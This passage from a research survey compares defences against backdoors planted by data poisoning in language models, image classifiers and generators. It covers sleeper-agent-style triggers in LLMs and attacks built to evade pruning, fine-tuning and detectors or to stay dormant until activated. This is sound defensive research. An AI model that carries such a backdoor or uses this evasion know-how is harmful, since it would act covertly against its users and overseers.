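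Correct labels may explain much of this success. If a triggered B image has the label B, channel b alone can learn to classify it, which then leaves little error to strengthen the trigger. With a wrong label, learning the main task increases the error on the triggered image. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned data can reliably backdoor LoRA adapters, so LoRA alone is not a dependable defence.

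### Learning less from harmful tokens

Slower training holds back everything the model could learn. An and colleagues hold back only the tokens that look harmful. Their method, Dual-Reference SFT, uses two fixed reference models, one with normal safety training and one that the defender has fine-tuned on toxic data. For each token in a training answer, let p be the probability that the safe model gives it and n the probability that the toxic model gives it. At the settings An and colleagues recommend, the method multiplies the usual training update by approximately

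2 × min(p / (p + n), 0.5).

If the safe model assigns the token at least as high a probability as the toxic model does, the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If the toxic model assigns it ten times the probability, the multiplier is 0.18, and at a hundred times it is 0.02. Training can therefore teach the maths answers in a mixed example and mostly skip the harmful one.

The defence relies on the target output being the kind of text that a toxic model is more likely to generate. If the attacker's target is a wrong film rating or praise for a product, both reference models will probably assign it about the same probability, and the model being fine-tuned will learn the backdoor at full speed.

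### Backdoor Token Unlearning

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, start from the observation that the parameters of trigger tokens change faster than those of ordinary tokens, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. They measured this in the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When the trigger was a rare word, its embedding changed much more than the average ordinary token's. The gap was about ten times as large when they trained only the embeddings as when they trained the whole model.

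The two observations can both be true. If a trigger word appears in 10% of the training texts, always with the same label, its embedding gets many updates in the same direction. An ordinary word appears in fewer texts and with different labels, so its updates are fewer and partly cancel. But the model learns the main task from thousands of words at once, so it can become good at that task before any single embedding has moved far.

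The method uses the movement to find the trigger:

1. Train only the embedding layer on the suspect data, and flag the tokens whose embeddings move furthest.
2. Remove everything between the embedding layer and the final classifier, train the embeddings again, and flag the tokens that move furthest.
3. Delete the tokens flagged in step 2 from the data and repeat that step. With the obvious triggers gone, subtler ones can stand out.
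4. For every flagged token, replace the numbers in its embedding that changed most with those of the padding token, which carries no meaning.
5. Fine-tune the model on a small amount of clean data.

The first three steps each flag the top 0.05% of the vocabulary, about 15 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. In step 4, a number counts as changed if it moved by at least d, the average distance that whole embeddings moved. Suppose d is 0.05 and training moves a token's first two numbers from (0.10, 0.20) to (0.60, 0.21). Only the first number counts as changed, so it is replaced with the padding token's value. If that value is 0, the new pair is (0, 0.21).

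This rule is strict because it compares a single number with the movement of a whole embedding. A BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so if a token's movement were spread evenly over them, the token would have to move about 28 times as far as the average before the method replaced anything. That should protect most ordinary words flagged by mistake, but it could also leave in place a trigger whose embedding changes only moderately.

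Jiang and colleagues tested the method on BERT with three text classification datasets. It reduced the ASR to below 10% on all three for triggers made of rare words or a fixed sentence. It also weakened triggers based on writing style and sentence structure, even though neither is a particular token. Jiang and colleagues found that the restyled texts often relied on conjunctions such as "when" and "if", which the method can detect. However, neutralising these words could damage a task that depends on conditions or timing.

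The method also worked on GPT-2, RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B, but only for classifying film reviews. Step 2 requires a classifier that works directly on embeddings, so the method would need changes to protect a model that writes free text.

### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose MB-Defense for models that follow general instructions. The defender adds her own backdoors to the suspect data, hoping the model will represent them and the attacker's backdoor in the same way. She then trains the model to drop her own backdoors, which aims to remove the attacker's too. The dummy backdoor used for repair is based on similar reasoning, but the defender plants it after the model has learned the attacker's backdoor. In MB-Defense, the model learns both together.

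1. **Defensive poisoning.** The defender chooses four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", and pairs each with a meaningless string of words. She replaces 1% of the training examples for each trigger, 4% in total, and trains the model on the result.
2. **Neutralisation.** She checks 128 examples by hand to make sure they are clean, and makes a copy of each with each of her triggers. She then fine-tunes the model to prefer the normal answer to the meaningless one on these copies.

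The loss in the second stage is

loss = cross-entropy on clean examples − λ × log σ(P(normal answer) / P(meaningless answer)),

where both probabilities are for an instruction that contains the defender's trigger, σ is the function from the invertible masks and λ is 0.1. As printed, this loss hardly works on a strong backdoor. If the meaningless answer is e¹⁰ times as likely as the normal one, the ratio is about 0.00005 and the second term has almost no gradient. The formula presumably should contain the logarithm of the ratio, which would be −10 and give a strong gradient.

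Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions so that the model gave rude answers to instructions containing the trigger. Stopping early would fail in the toy classifier at that poisoning rate. In the table, "plain fine-tuning" uses the same 128 clean examples, and fine-mixing first replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model from elsewhere. The table shows attack success rates on 218 test instructions, as judged by GPT-4o.

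| Model | Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama2-7B | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-7B | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama2-7B | GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare token | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
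| Qwen3-8B | Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o's writing style | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MB-Defense stopped nearly every attack, including those whose triggers look nothing like "mn" or "bb". On Llama2-7B, it did not lower average clean accuracy, the share of ordinary instructions that the model answered properly. On Qwen3-8B, clean accuracy averaged 78.5%, compared with 81.8% without a defence, 86.3% with fine-mixing and 90.4% for a model trained without poisoned data. Unlike MB-Defense, fine-mixing requires a trustworthy clean model.

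These results are better than the experiments on dummy backdoors suggested. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a dummy whose goal differed from the attacker's, the attacker's backdoor mostly survived. Kim and Lee's meaningless strings also differ from the attacker's goal, yet the ASR fell to almost zero. Learning the backdoors together may make them share components. But Kim and Lee's comparison with plain fine-tuning, like the tests of the dummy backdoor, doesn't rule out that training the model to answer normally despite a strange token is enough by itself.

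*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a related, earlier defence that adds harmless triggers with *safe* labels to the training data, so that the model learns to override malicious triggers.

### Isolating the backdoor in one expert

A defender can let the model learn the backdoor in a part that she later removes. Removing a LoRA adapter is a crude version of this. When *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) set the output matrix of backdoored adapters to zero, the ASR fell to 0%, so the frozen base model contained none of the backdoor. Zeroing the matrix also removes everything useful that the adapter has learned.

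A method from late 2026 tries to separate the two. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, describes it as follows:

1. Add several specialised blocks, or experts, to the model, along with a mechanism that distributes work among them.
2. During fine-tuning, steer the malicious behaviour into one designated expert.
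3. Before using the model, set a single control parameter to zero, which switches that expert off.

In the toy classifier, one expert would hold the weights of 3 on channels a and b, and the designated expert would hold the weight of 4 on channel t:

score of B = 3b + g × 4t.

Setting g to 0 removes the backdoor and leaves all clean scores unchanged. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the model. She decides in advance where the backdoor should go, whereas with TopKLoRA she has to search a finished adapter for the responsible units.

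Antipov reports tests on four model families, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task. In most tests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, and the quality of ordinary answers changed little. These figures come only from the press report, and the defence may have failed in some tests.

The steering is the hard part because the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The training has to separate them by some other sign, such as how quickly the model learns them. If that sign is unreliable, part of the backdoor will end up in the experts that stay on. An attacker can also mix poisoned and ordinary content in one example, as An and colleagues did, which would make the separation harder. Antipov outlines the steering but doesn't give the rule behind it, so it's difficult to judge how well it would work in these cases.

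### What each defence needs

| Defence | Trusted clean data | What it assumes about the backdoor | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or slower training | Only to check accuracy | The model learns it after the main task | Nothing |
| Dual-Reference SFT | None, but a toxic dataset | Its target output is openly harmful | Two reference models |
| Backdoor Token Unlearning | A small set | It depends on particular tokens | Three rounds of embedding training |
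| MB-Defense | 128 examples | It shares components with the defender's backdoors | Four triggers and a second training stage |
| Expert isolation | None mentioned by Antipov | Training can steer it into one expert | Several experts and a router |

No defence in the table requires access to the trigger, but each relies on an assumption about how the backdoor behaves. PAD-FT, which picks its own clean images from the poisoned set, similarly relies on the examples with the lowest loss being clean.

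Shortening training is the easiest defence to try, but it is the hardest to time well. In the toy classifier, clean accuracy reaches 100% at once and stays there while the trigger grows stronger, so the defender can't tell from accuracy that she has trained for too long. The safest rule is to stop as soon as accuracy levels off.

### If the data turn out to be clean

Defenders will often run these methods on unpoisoned data, where the methods have different drawbacks. With shorter training, the model fails to learn rare but legitimate patterns. Suppose that 5% of the images look like A but belong to B, and a small feature in the corner identifies them. These data have the same form as the poisoning example above, so if the defender stops training within the window, the model will not learn the exception, just as it would not have learned the trigger.

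Backdoor Token Unlearning flags the same number of tokens whether or not there is a trigger. On clean film reviews, the embeddings that move furthest probably belong to sentiment words such as "terrible". The strict replacement rule and the final fine-tuning should limit the damage, but they may not prevent it.

MB-Defense puts backdoors into a model that would otherwise have had none. If the second stage fails to remove them completely, a user who types "mn" may get a string of random words. Meaningless outputs are a good choice because a leftover backdoor is then a nuisance rather than a danger.

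With expert isolation, the designated expert may learn ordinary skills if there is no backdoor for it to learn. The defender can check by comparing the model's answers with the expert on and off. If the answers are worse with it off, removing the expert would lose useful skills, but keeping it could also keep a backdoor, which a test on clean inputs can't rule out.

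## How much model quality does suppression cost?

Most of the defences above reduce clean accuracy, some by a fraction of a percentage point and others by more than ten points. This is partly because some channels are used for both the trigger and ordinary inputs, and partly because defenders often have very little clean data for repairing the damage. Defenders also can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they may stop too early or give up more accuracy than necessary.

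### Why accuracy can fall before the backdoor does

Suppose that channel t in the toy classifier also does some useful work. One B image in ten is a hard case, such as an unusual photograph, with a at 0.6, b at 0 and t at 1. If the defender puts a mask m on channel t, the scores are:

| Image | Score of A | Score of B | Classified as B when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard B image | 1.8 | 4m | m is above 0.45 |
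| A, with trigger | 3 | 8m | m is above 0.375 |

No value of m stops the trigger and also preserves accuracy on the hard images, because as the defender lowers m from 1, the model loses accuracy on those images before the trigger stops working. If half of all images belong to B, accuracy falls from 100% to 95% while the backdoor still works every time.

Fine-tuning can recover the hard images, for example by training channel b to respond to them, but only if the clean data contain some. A random sample of 20 images has about a one-in-three chance of containing none. A network can also overfit a very small dataset by relying on details that don't generalise. This helps explain why FT-SAM reduced accuracy far more in Dunnett and colleagues' tests with two images per class than in those with 100.

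### Choosing a threshold without the trigger

Every pruning or masking method has a setting that determines how much it removes. The usual rule, introduced by Liu and colleagues with Fine-Pruning, is to stop when clean accuracy drops. This works only if the method removes trigger channels before useful ones, and even then accuracy is a poor indicator of when the backdoor has failed. With Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, for example, the BadNets backdoor failed abruptly while accuracy barely changed.

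A small clean dataset also makes the drop in accuracy hard to measure. Suppose pruning spoils the answers on 4% of images and corrects them on 1%, so the true drop is three points. If the defender tests this on 100 images kept out of training, the standard error of the measured drop is about 2.2 points, so she could easily see a drop of one point or five. She would need about 2,000 images to reduce the standard error to half a point. Testing on the training images doesn't solve the problem, because overfitting makes the model look too accurate on them.

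A defender can also reconstruct a likely trigger and use it in place of the real one. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. Pruning brought the real trigger's attack success rate close to zero even when the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor poorly. A rough reconstruction may therefore be enough to find the channels to prune. It is less useful for deciding when to stop pruning, because its success rate is low even before pruning starts.

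### The defence effectiveness rating

Researchers often combine the two results in one number, the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

Both falls are fractions, so 94 percentage points counts as 0.94. The rating runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. If a defence reduces the ASR from 99% to 5% and accuracy from 94% to 91%, the rating is (0.94 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.955. The table compares this with three other cases.

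| Defence | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss of accuracy | 99% | 5% | 94% | 91% | 0.955 |
| Large loss of accuracy | 99% | 0% | 94% | 86% | 0.955 |
| No effect | 99% | 99% | 94% | 94% | 0.500 |
| Network always gives one class, not the target | 99% | 0% | 94% | 10% | 0.575 |

The first two defences get the same score, although one raises the error rate on clean images from 6% to 9% and the other to 14%. The last network is useless, yet it scores higher than the undefended network.

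The rating gives a point of ASR and a point of accuracy equal weight, but their value depends on how people use the model. Lost accuracy affects every user on every input, while ASR matters only when someone uses the trigger. Giving up five more points of accuracy to remove the last five points of ASR might be worthwhile if the trigger could make a car ignore a stop sign, but it probably wouldn't be for a photo-sorting app.

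One advantage of the rating over a simple average is that it doesn't count gains in accuracy, so a large gain on one weak network can't offset losses on the others. Such gains raised the average accuracy for FT-SAM and TSBD, even though accuracy fell for most of the attacks.

### A full curve for a molecule generator

A curve over many settings is more informative than a single score. Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) provide such a curve in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* for DiGress, a diffusion model that generates molecules by starting from a random graph of atoms and bonds and correcting it step by step. The attacker inserts a three-atom fragment with chemically impossible bonds into 5% of the training molecules, then activates the backdoor by drawing the starting graph from a different distribution. The aim is to make DiGress generate an invalid molecule.

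The model was trained on QM9, a collection of small molecules. Fine-tuning it on clean molecules for 100 epochs barely affected the backdoor, leaving the ASR at 99%. Wang and colleagues then tried Fine-Pruning, with five epochs of fine-tuning. The next table shows their results. Its rating uses validity, the share of ordinary outputs that are chemically valid, in place of clean accuracy.

| Neurons pruned | ASR | Valid outputs without the trigger | Rating |
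|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 95% | 97% | 0.525 |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 0.665 |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 0.675 |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 0.555 |

Pruning the first 20% did not reduce validity, but the backdoor still worked two times out of three. A defender who stopped at the first drop in quality would end up with this model. Increasing pruning to 30% lowered the ASR by another 13 points and validity by 11. The model with 30% pruned has a slightly better rating, although many chemists would probably prefer the one with 20% pruned.

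At 40% pruning, most of the remaining ASR of 47%, which Wang and colleagues describe as non-negligible, was probably general damage. Their ASR is the share of triggered outputs that are invalid, and 45% of ordinary outputs were invalid too. Pruning had nearly removed the backdoor, but it had also badly damaged the generator. Subtracting the ordinary failure rate from the ASR gives a gap of 97 points before pruning, 64 at 20%, 40 at 30% and 2 at 40%.

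Wang and colleagues also measured uniqueness, the share of generated molecules that differ from one another. It was 100% at every level of pruning, even when nearly half the molecules were invalid, so measuring uniqueness alone would have made pruning look harmless.

### Pruning text-to-image models

A text-to-image model has no single correct output, so researchers can't measure its clean accuracy directly. They usually report two other measures.

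The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of those features in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where μ is the list of average features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this becomes the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated images have 5 and 3, the FID is 9 + 4 = 13. Lower is better.

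The CLIP score measures whether an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a suitable caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, often multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

The measures complement each other, because a model can get a good FID with realistic images that ignore the prompts, or a good CLIP score with crude but recognisable ones. FID also depends on the number of images, so values from different papers may not be comparable. For instance, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) calculates it from 10,000 captions, while *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000.

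Chen and colleagues pruned a backdoored version of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The backdoor responds to a prompt's meaning, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it.

| Share pruned | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25.32 | 23.83 |
| 10% | 98% | 24.49 | 27.06 |
| 20% | 100% | 24.13 | 27.16 |
| 30% | 97% | 23.23 | 27.26 |
| 40% | 63% | 21.89 | 29.52 |
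| 50% | 0% | 17.36 | 47.53 |
| 60% | 0% | 18.40 | 45.10 |
| 70% | 0% | 20.58 | 35.46 |
| 80% | 0% | 20.35 | 40.33 |
| 90% | 0% | 16.42 | 64.48 |

Here quality declined before the backdoor weakened, with both measures already worse at 20% while the ASR was still 100%. The ASR reached zero only at 50%, where the FID had doubled. A clean model had a CLIP score of 26.44 on ordinary prompts and 9.63 when Chen and colleagues tested it for the attacker's target, so a score of 17.36 is about halfway from a good match to a poor one.

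One likely reason for the large loss of quality is that the attacker edits the matrices that carry the meaning of every prompt into the image. All ordinary prompts therefore use the same matrices as the trigger.

Pruning 70% unexpectedly gave better images than pruning 50%, perhaps because the results are noisy or the pruned model behaves unpredictably. Either way, a defender who stops at the first large drop in quality may miss the best setting. The test doesn't appear to include fine-tuning after pruning, which might have recovered some of the quality. In *Diff-Cleanse*, training the pruned model to match the unpruned model's predictions consistently lowered the FID.

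Backdoored image generators can also affect classifiers that other people train on their output. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) tested Fine-Pruning in this situation and found no setting that combined high clean accuracy with a low ASR.

### Damage to a language model's written answers

Many papers on language models measure quality with multiple-choice benchmarks, which the model often answers with a single token. These tests can miss errors that appear only in longer texts. Suppose a defence adds a 1-in-200 chance of error at each token. A one-token answer would contain such an error 0.5% of the time, while a 200-token answer would contain at least one 63% of the time.

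*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while it writes, as LoRA-Patch does. The study used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The steering didn't work well either. One steering direction came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, based on six questions Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. This direction did no better than random ones. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

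The article *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a test based on directly grading models' written answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B had a backdoor that made them give a fixed refusal whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Another language model graded their answers to 256 prompts, with and without the trigger, as good, strange, wrong or refused. Its grades matched a person's on 256 of 280 answers.

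The first defence set the attention heads most involved in the backdoor to zero. In Qwen, ordinary answers began to worsen when two heads were removed, while the ASR was still 99.2%. Removing four heads lowered the ASR only to 84.4%. In Llama, the ASR hardly changed until 32 heads were removed, and by then ordinary answers had worsened too. Neither model had a setting that weakened the backdoor without harming normal use.

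The second defence subtracted a "backdoor vector" from one layer. In Llama, the ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers to triggered prompts. At layer 20, the model mostly gave a slightly different refusal instead of the fixed one. At the best layer, only 30.5% of answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with 65.6% of the model's ordinary answers. Choosing a setting by ASR alone can therefore lead to a worse model, even for a researcher who knows the trigger.

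### Which quality tests should a defence paper include?

Clean accuracy for each attack and each class is a reasonable minimum for classifiers. In the toy example above, the overall loss of five points falls entirely on class B, where one image in ten is now wrong. Papers should also report:

- The ASR and quality at every pruning rate or threshold tested, marking the setting that a defender without the trigger would have chosen.
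- Results for several amounts of clean data, with repeated random samples, since a small sample may happen to leave out important cases.
- The effect on a model that never had a backdoor, since a defence such as MMAC can lower its accuracy too.
- For image generators, both FID and CLIP score, calculated from the same prompts before and after the defence. For other generators, the rate at which ordinary outputs already meet the definition of a successful attack.
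- For language models, graded written answers to ordinary and triggered prompts, alongside any multiple-choice benchmark. Tests should include harmful requests as well, because a defence can weaken safety training, as CROW did in Gemma.

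## Do the defences work against attacks they were not designed for?

Most of the results on image classifiers above come from much the same kind of test. Researchers train networks on a few small datasets, usually CIFAR-10 and often Tiny ImageNet or GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They plant a fixed set of published backdoors, run each defence at its default settings and compare the attack success rates (ASR). The attacks mostly belong to five types:

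| Type | Examples | What the trigger does |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadNets | Puts the same small pattern on every image |
| Blended | Blended | Mixes a faint picture into the whole image |
| Warped | WaNet | Slightly bends the image |
| Input-specific | Input-aware, SSBA | Uses a different pattern for each image |
| Clean-label | Label-consistent | Appears only on training images that already belong to the target class |

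All of these attacks date from 2021 or earlier. A defence developed on them may depend on a feature that they share but a later attack lacks.

### How much results vary between attacks

*BackdoorBench* (2024) tries to make comparisons of attacks and defences fairer. It argues that differing settings and hard-to-reproduce code had led to unreliable and sometimes false conclusions. It tests attacks and defences on four network types and four datasets, at five poisoning rates, and provides the code, trained models and a leaderboard. The tests cover 11,492 attack–defence pairings, or about 144 for each combination of network, dataset and poisoning rate if they are evenly spread.

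A common benchmark makes results comparable, but an average over its attacks can still mislead. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) ran 12 attacks against nine repair methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table gives the ASR for seven attacks and seven defences. Adaptive-Blend tries to give triggered images the same features as ordinary ones, and Narcissus is a newer clean-label attack.

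| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | FT-SAM | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 43.96% | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% | 2.84% | 13.10% |
| Blended | 99.61% | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 57.98% | 1.73% | 100% |
| WaNet | 0.99% | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
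| Input-aware | 2.16% | 1.22% | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.42% | 2.87% | 0.00% |
| Label-consistent | 88.52% | 93.57% | 24.43% | 0.38% | 33.60% | 1.91% | 13.11% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 98.73% | 95.50% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 1.56% | 22.40% | 1.19% |
| Narcissus | 92.91% | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% | 23.98% | 54.22% |

Every defence here, even plain fine-tuning, stopped WaNet and Input-aware, so results on these two attacks do little to show which defence is better. A paper's main result can also depend heavily on which attacks it tests. Plain fine-tuning leaves an average attack success rate of 1.6% on WaNet and Input-aware, but 94.1% on Blended and the label-consistent attack.

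FT-SAM did best on CIFAR-10, but it was much less effective against some attacks on a larger dataset, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-aware to between 0.4% and 2.2%. However, the ASR of two attacks with optimised triggers remained high: 83.37% for Narcissus, compared with 23.98% on CIFAR-10, and 98.90% for AdvDoor, compared with 1.23%. The Lipschitz-based pruning method stopped WaNet on CIFAR-10 but left its ASR at 99.78% on the ImageNet subset.

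Results also differ between research groups that use the same dataset. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-based method left an ASR of 0.54% here and 99.74% in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two experiments differed in their networks and poisoning settings, but a defender is unlikely to know which one her own model resembles.

### Dormant channels

Fine-Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses channels that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. Each unit adds up incoming pulses over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. These networks suit event cameras, which record when each pixel gets brighter or darker. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, and every poisoned recording keeps its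 correct label.

The researchers ranked the units in the last spiking layer before the output by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings. They removed the least active units first and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. They tested two types of network on three datasets, with three training runs for each of the six combinations. The attack success rate didn't change in three combinations. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so even the largest drop could be due to chance.

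Riaño and colleagues explain that the network learns a clean-label trigger through neurons it already uses for ordinary recordings, so the backdoor has no dormant neurons. In the toy classifier, the trigger would act through channel b instead of channel t. This is plausible, but correct labels may not be the reason. Blended changes the labels of its poisoned images, and in Xu and Koffas's tests it survived Fine-Pruning even better than the label-consistent attack. Another possible cause is the ranking, which averages each unit's firing over time and so discards the timing, the only thing the trigger changes.

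The experiment tested only the pruning half of Fine-Pruning. Riaño and colleagues expect that fine-tuning afterwards would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. But Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning because it can reach a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate, so the complete method might have done better.

A defender who has the training data may not need to repair the network. Riaño and colleagues built a filter that compares the timing of events in each recording with that in clean recordings. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it found 93% to 100% of the poisoned recordings. But they designed it knowing that the trigger changed the timing, so an attacker who knew about the filter might evade it.

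### Separable features

Feature Shift Tuning relies on fine-tuning with clean images to separate the features of triggered images from those of the target class. This works only if the clean images affect how the network treats the features of triggered images. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested an attack that gives triggered images features rarely found in clean ones. They argue that clean images then provide almost no gradient for correcting the network's response to the trigger.

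The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after Feature Shift Tuning. For comparison, it gives the highest ASR among six other attacks, including BadNets, Blended and SSBA, at the same poisoning rate.

| Dataset | DSA, 5% poisoned | Highest other | DSA, 1% poisoned | Highest other | DSA, 0.5% poisoned | Highest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 1.5% | 96.7% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
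| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 13.8% | 79.4% | 8.6% | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| GTSRB | 52.2% | 0.6% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 71.3% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 31.5% | 1.3% |

The 13.8% belongs to WaveAttack, whose trigger uses high-frequency patterns. All the other comparison figures are in single digits.

Pruning did no better against DSA on CIFAR-10. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed almost no neurons at any threshold and left the ASR at 100%. This fits the toy classifier, where unlearning on clean images can't expose channel t if those images never activate it. With Fine-Pruning, the ASR stayed high until nearly all of the layer's 512 channels had been pruned, and by then the network had also lost its clean accuracy.

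A missing gradient can't fully explain why Feature Shift Tuning failed, because its penalty changes the final layer regardless of what the clean images contain. The kind of trigger may also matter, because Wang and colleagues optimised theirs partly so that a clean network would assign triggered images to the target class. Some of the remaining ASR may therefore come from mistakes that a clean network would also make. Measuring the trigger's ASR on a clean network would show how much.

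An independent replication would also be useful. Wang and colleagues describe Feature Shift Tuning as sharpness-aware in one place and as weighted by Fisher information (a measure of how much each weight matters) in another, and neither matches the method that Min and colleagues published. Several GTSRB results, including WaveAttack's accuracy and ASR without a defence at two poisoning rates, are also identical to the CIFAR-10 results to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

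The single-digit results for ordinary attacks are also uncertain. Feature Shift Tuning reduced the attack success rate of Blended to 2.1% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Xu and Koffas found a rate of 100%. Both experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Wang and colleagues gave the defence about twice as much clean data, which might explain part of the gap.

### Outlying weights

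FT-SAM and the Lipschitz-based method both look for unusually large weights. To see whether backdoors depend on such outliers, Xu and Koffas measured the trigger-activated change of each neuron in networks with different backdoors. In each network, some neurons responded to the trigger far more strongly than neurons in a clean network did. This was true even of attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or make the features of triggered images look ordinary.

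On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine repair methods. Xu and Koffas count an attack as failed when its attack success rate (ASR) falls below 60%, which is a lenient threshold. With a threshold of 10%, none of the nine methods would have stopped Narcissus. A defender who can't measure the ASR also wouldn't know which method had worked.

They then tested an attack called Grond, in which the attacker controls the training and keeps any one channel's weights from standing out. The backdoor therefore spreads across the network. The defences did much worse against it:

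| Defence | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04% | 92.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.28% | 82.96% |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.73% | 90.96% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 94.01% | 84.04% |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 87.89% | 86.82% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 85.22% | 84.63% |
| FT-SAM | 80.07% | 76.92% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 99.92% | 92.71% |

The Lipschitz-based method failed because it removes outlier channels, and the trigger channels are not outliers. But Fine-Pruning and Feature Shift Tuning don't look for large weights, and they failed too. Grond's trigger, like those of AdvDoor and Narcissus, is a faint pattern optimised on a separate clean network. Such patterns can make even networks without a backdoor misclassify inputs, which may explain part of the remaining ASR.

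The weights also seem to matter. When Xu and Koffas added the same limit on weights to other common attacks, most became harder to remove. The evidence is therefore strong that a defence can't rely on finding outlying weights, but it is less clear how much of Grond's success is due to their absence.

### Backdoors that are inactive when the defence runs

A defence that looks for a backdoor's effects can only detect a backdoor that is active when the defence runs. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders whose backdoor stays dormant until a user fine-tunes them on clean data. In their main test, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder to recognise 45 kinds of scene in aerial and satellite images. Clean fine-tuning at worst leaves an ordinary backdoor in place, but here it activated the backdoor, raising the ASR from 0.01% to 87.05%.

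The researchers applied two repair methods to the dormant encoder. With Fine-Pruning, the ASR after the user's fine-tuning was 60.46%. The other method, MIMIC, trains a new encoder to imitate a clean one. The ASR was 0.33% right after this repair, but the user's fine-tuning raised it to 19.93%. When the defender had no clean encoder and used a pruned copy of the suspect one instead, the final ASR was 47.49%.

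Pruning after the user's fine-tuning, when the backdoor was already active, lowered the ASR to 20.13%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.87% to 61.69%. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, two detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, flagged none of the five encoders while their backdoors were dormant. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five, but the attacker's target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious.

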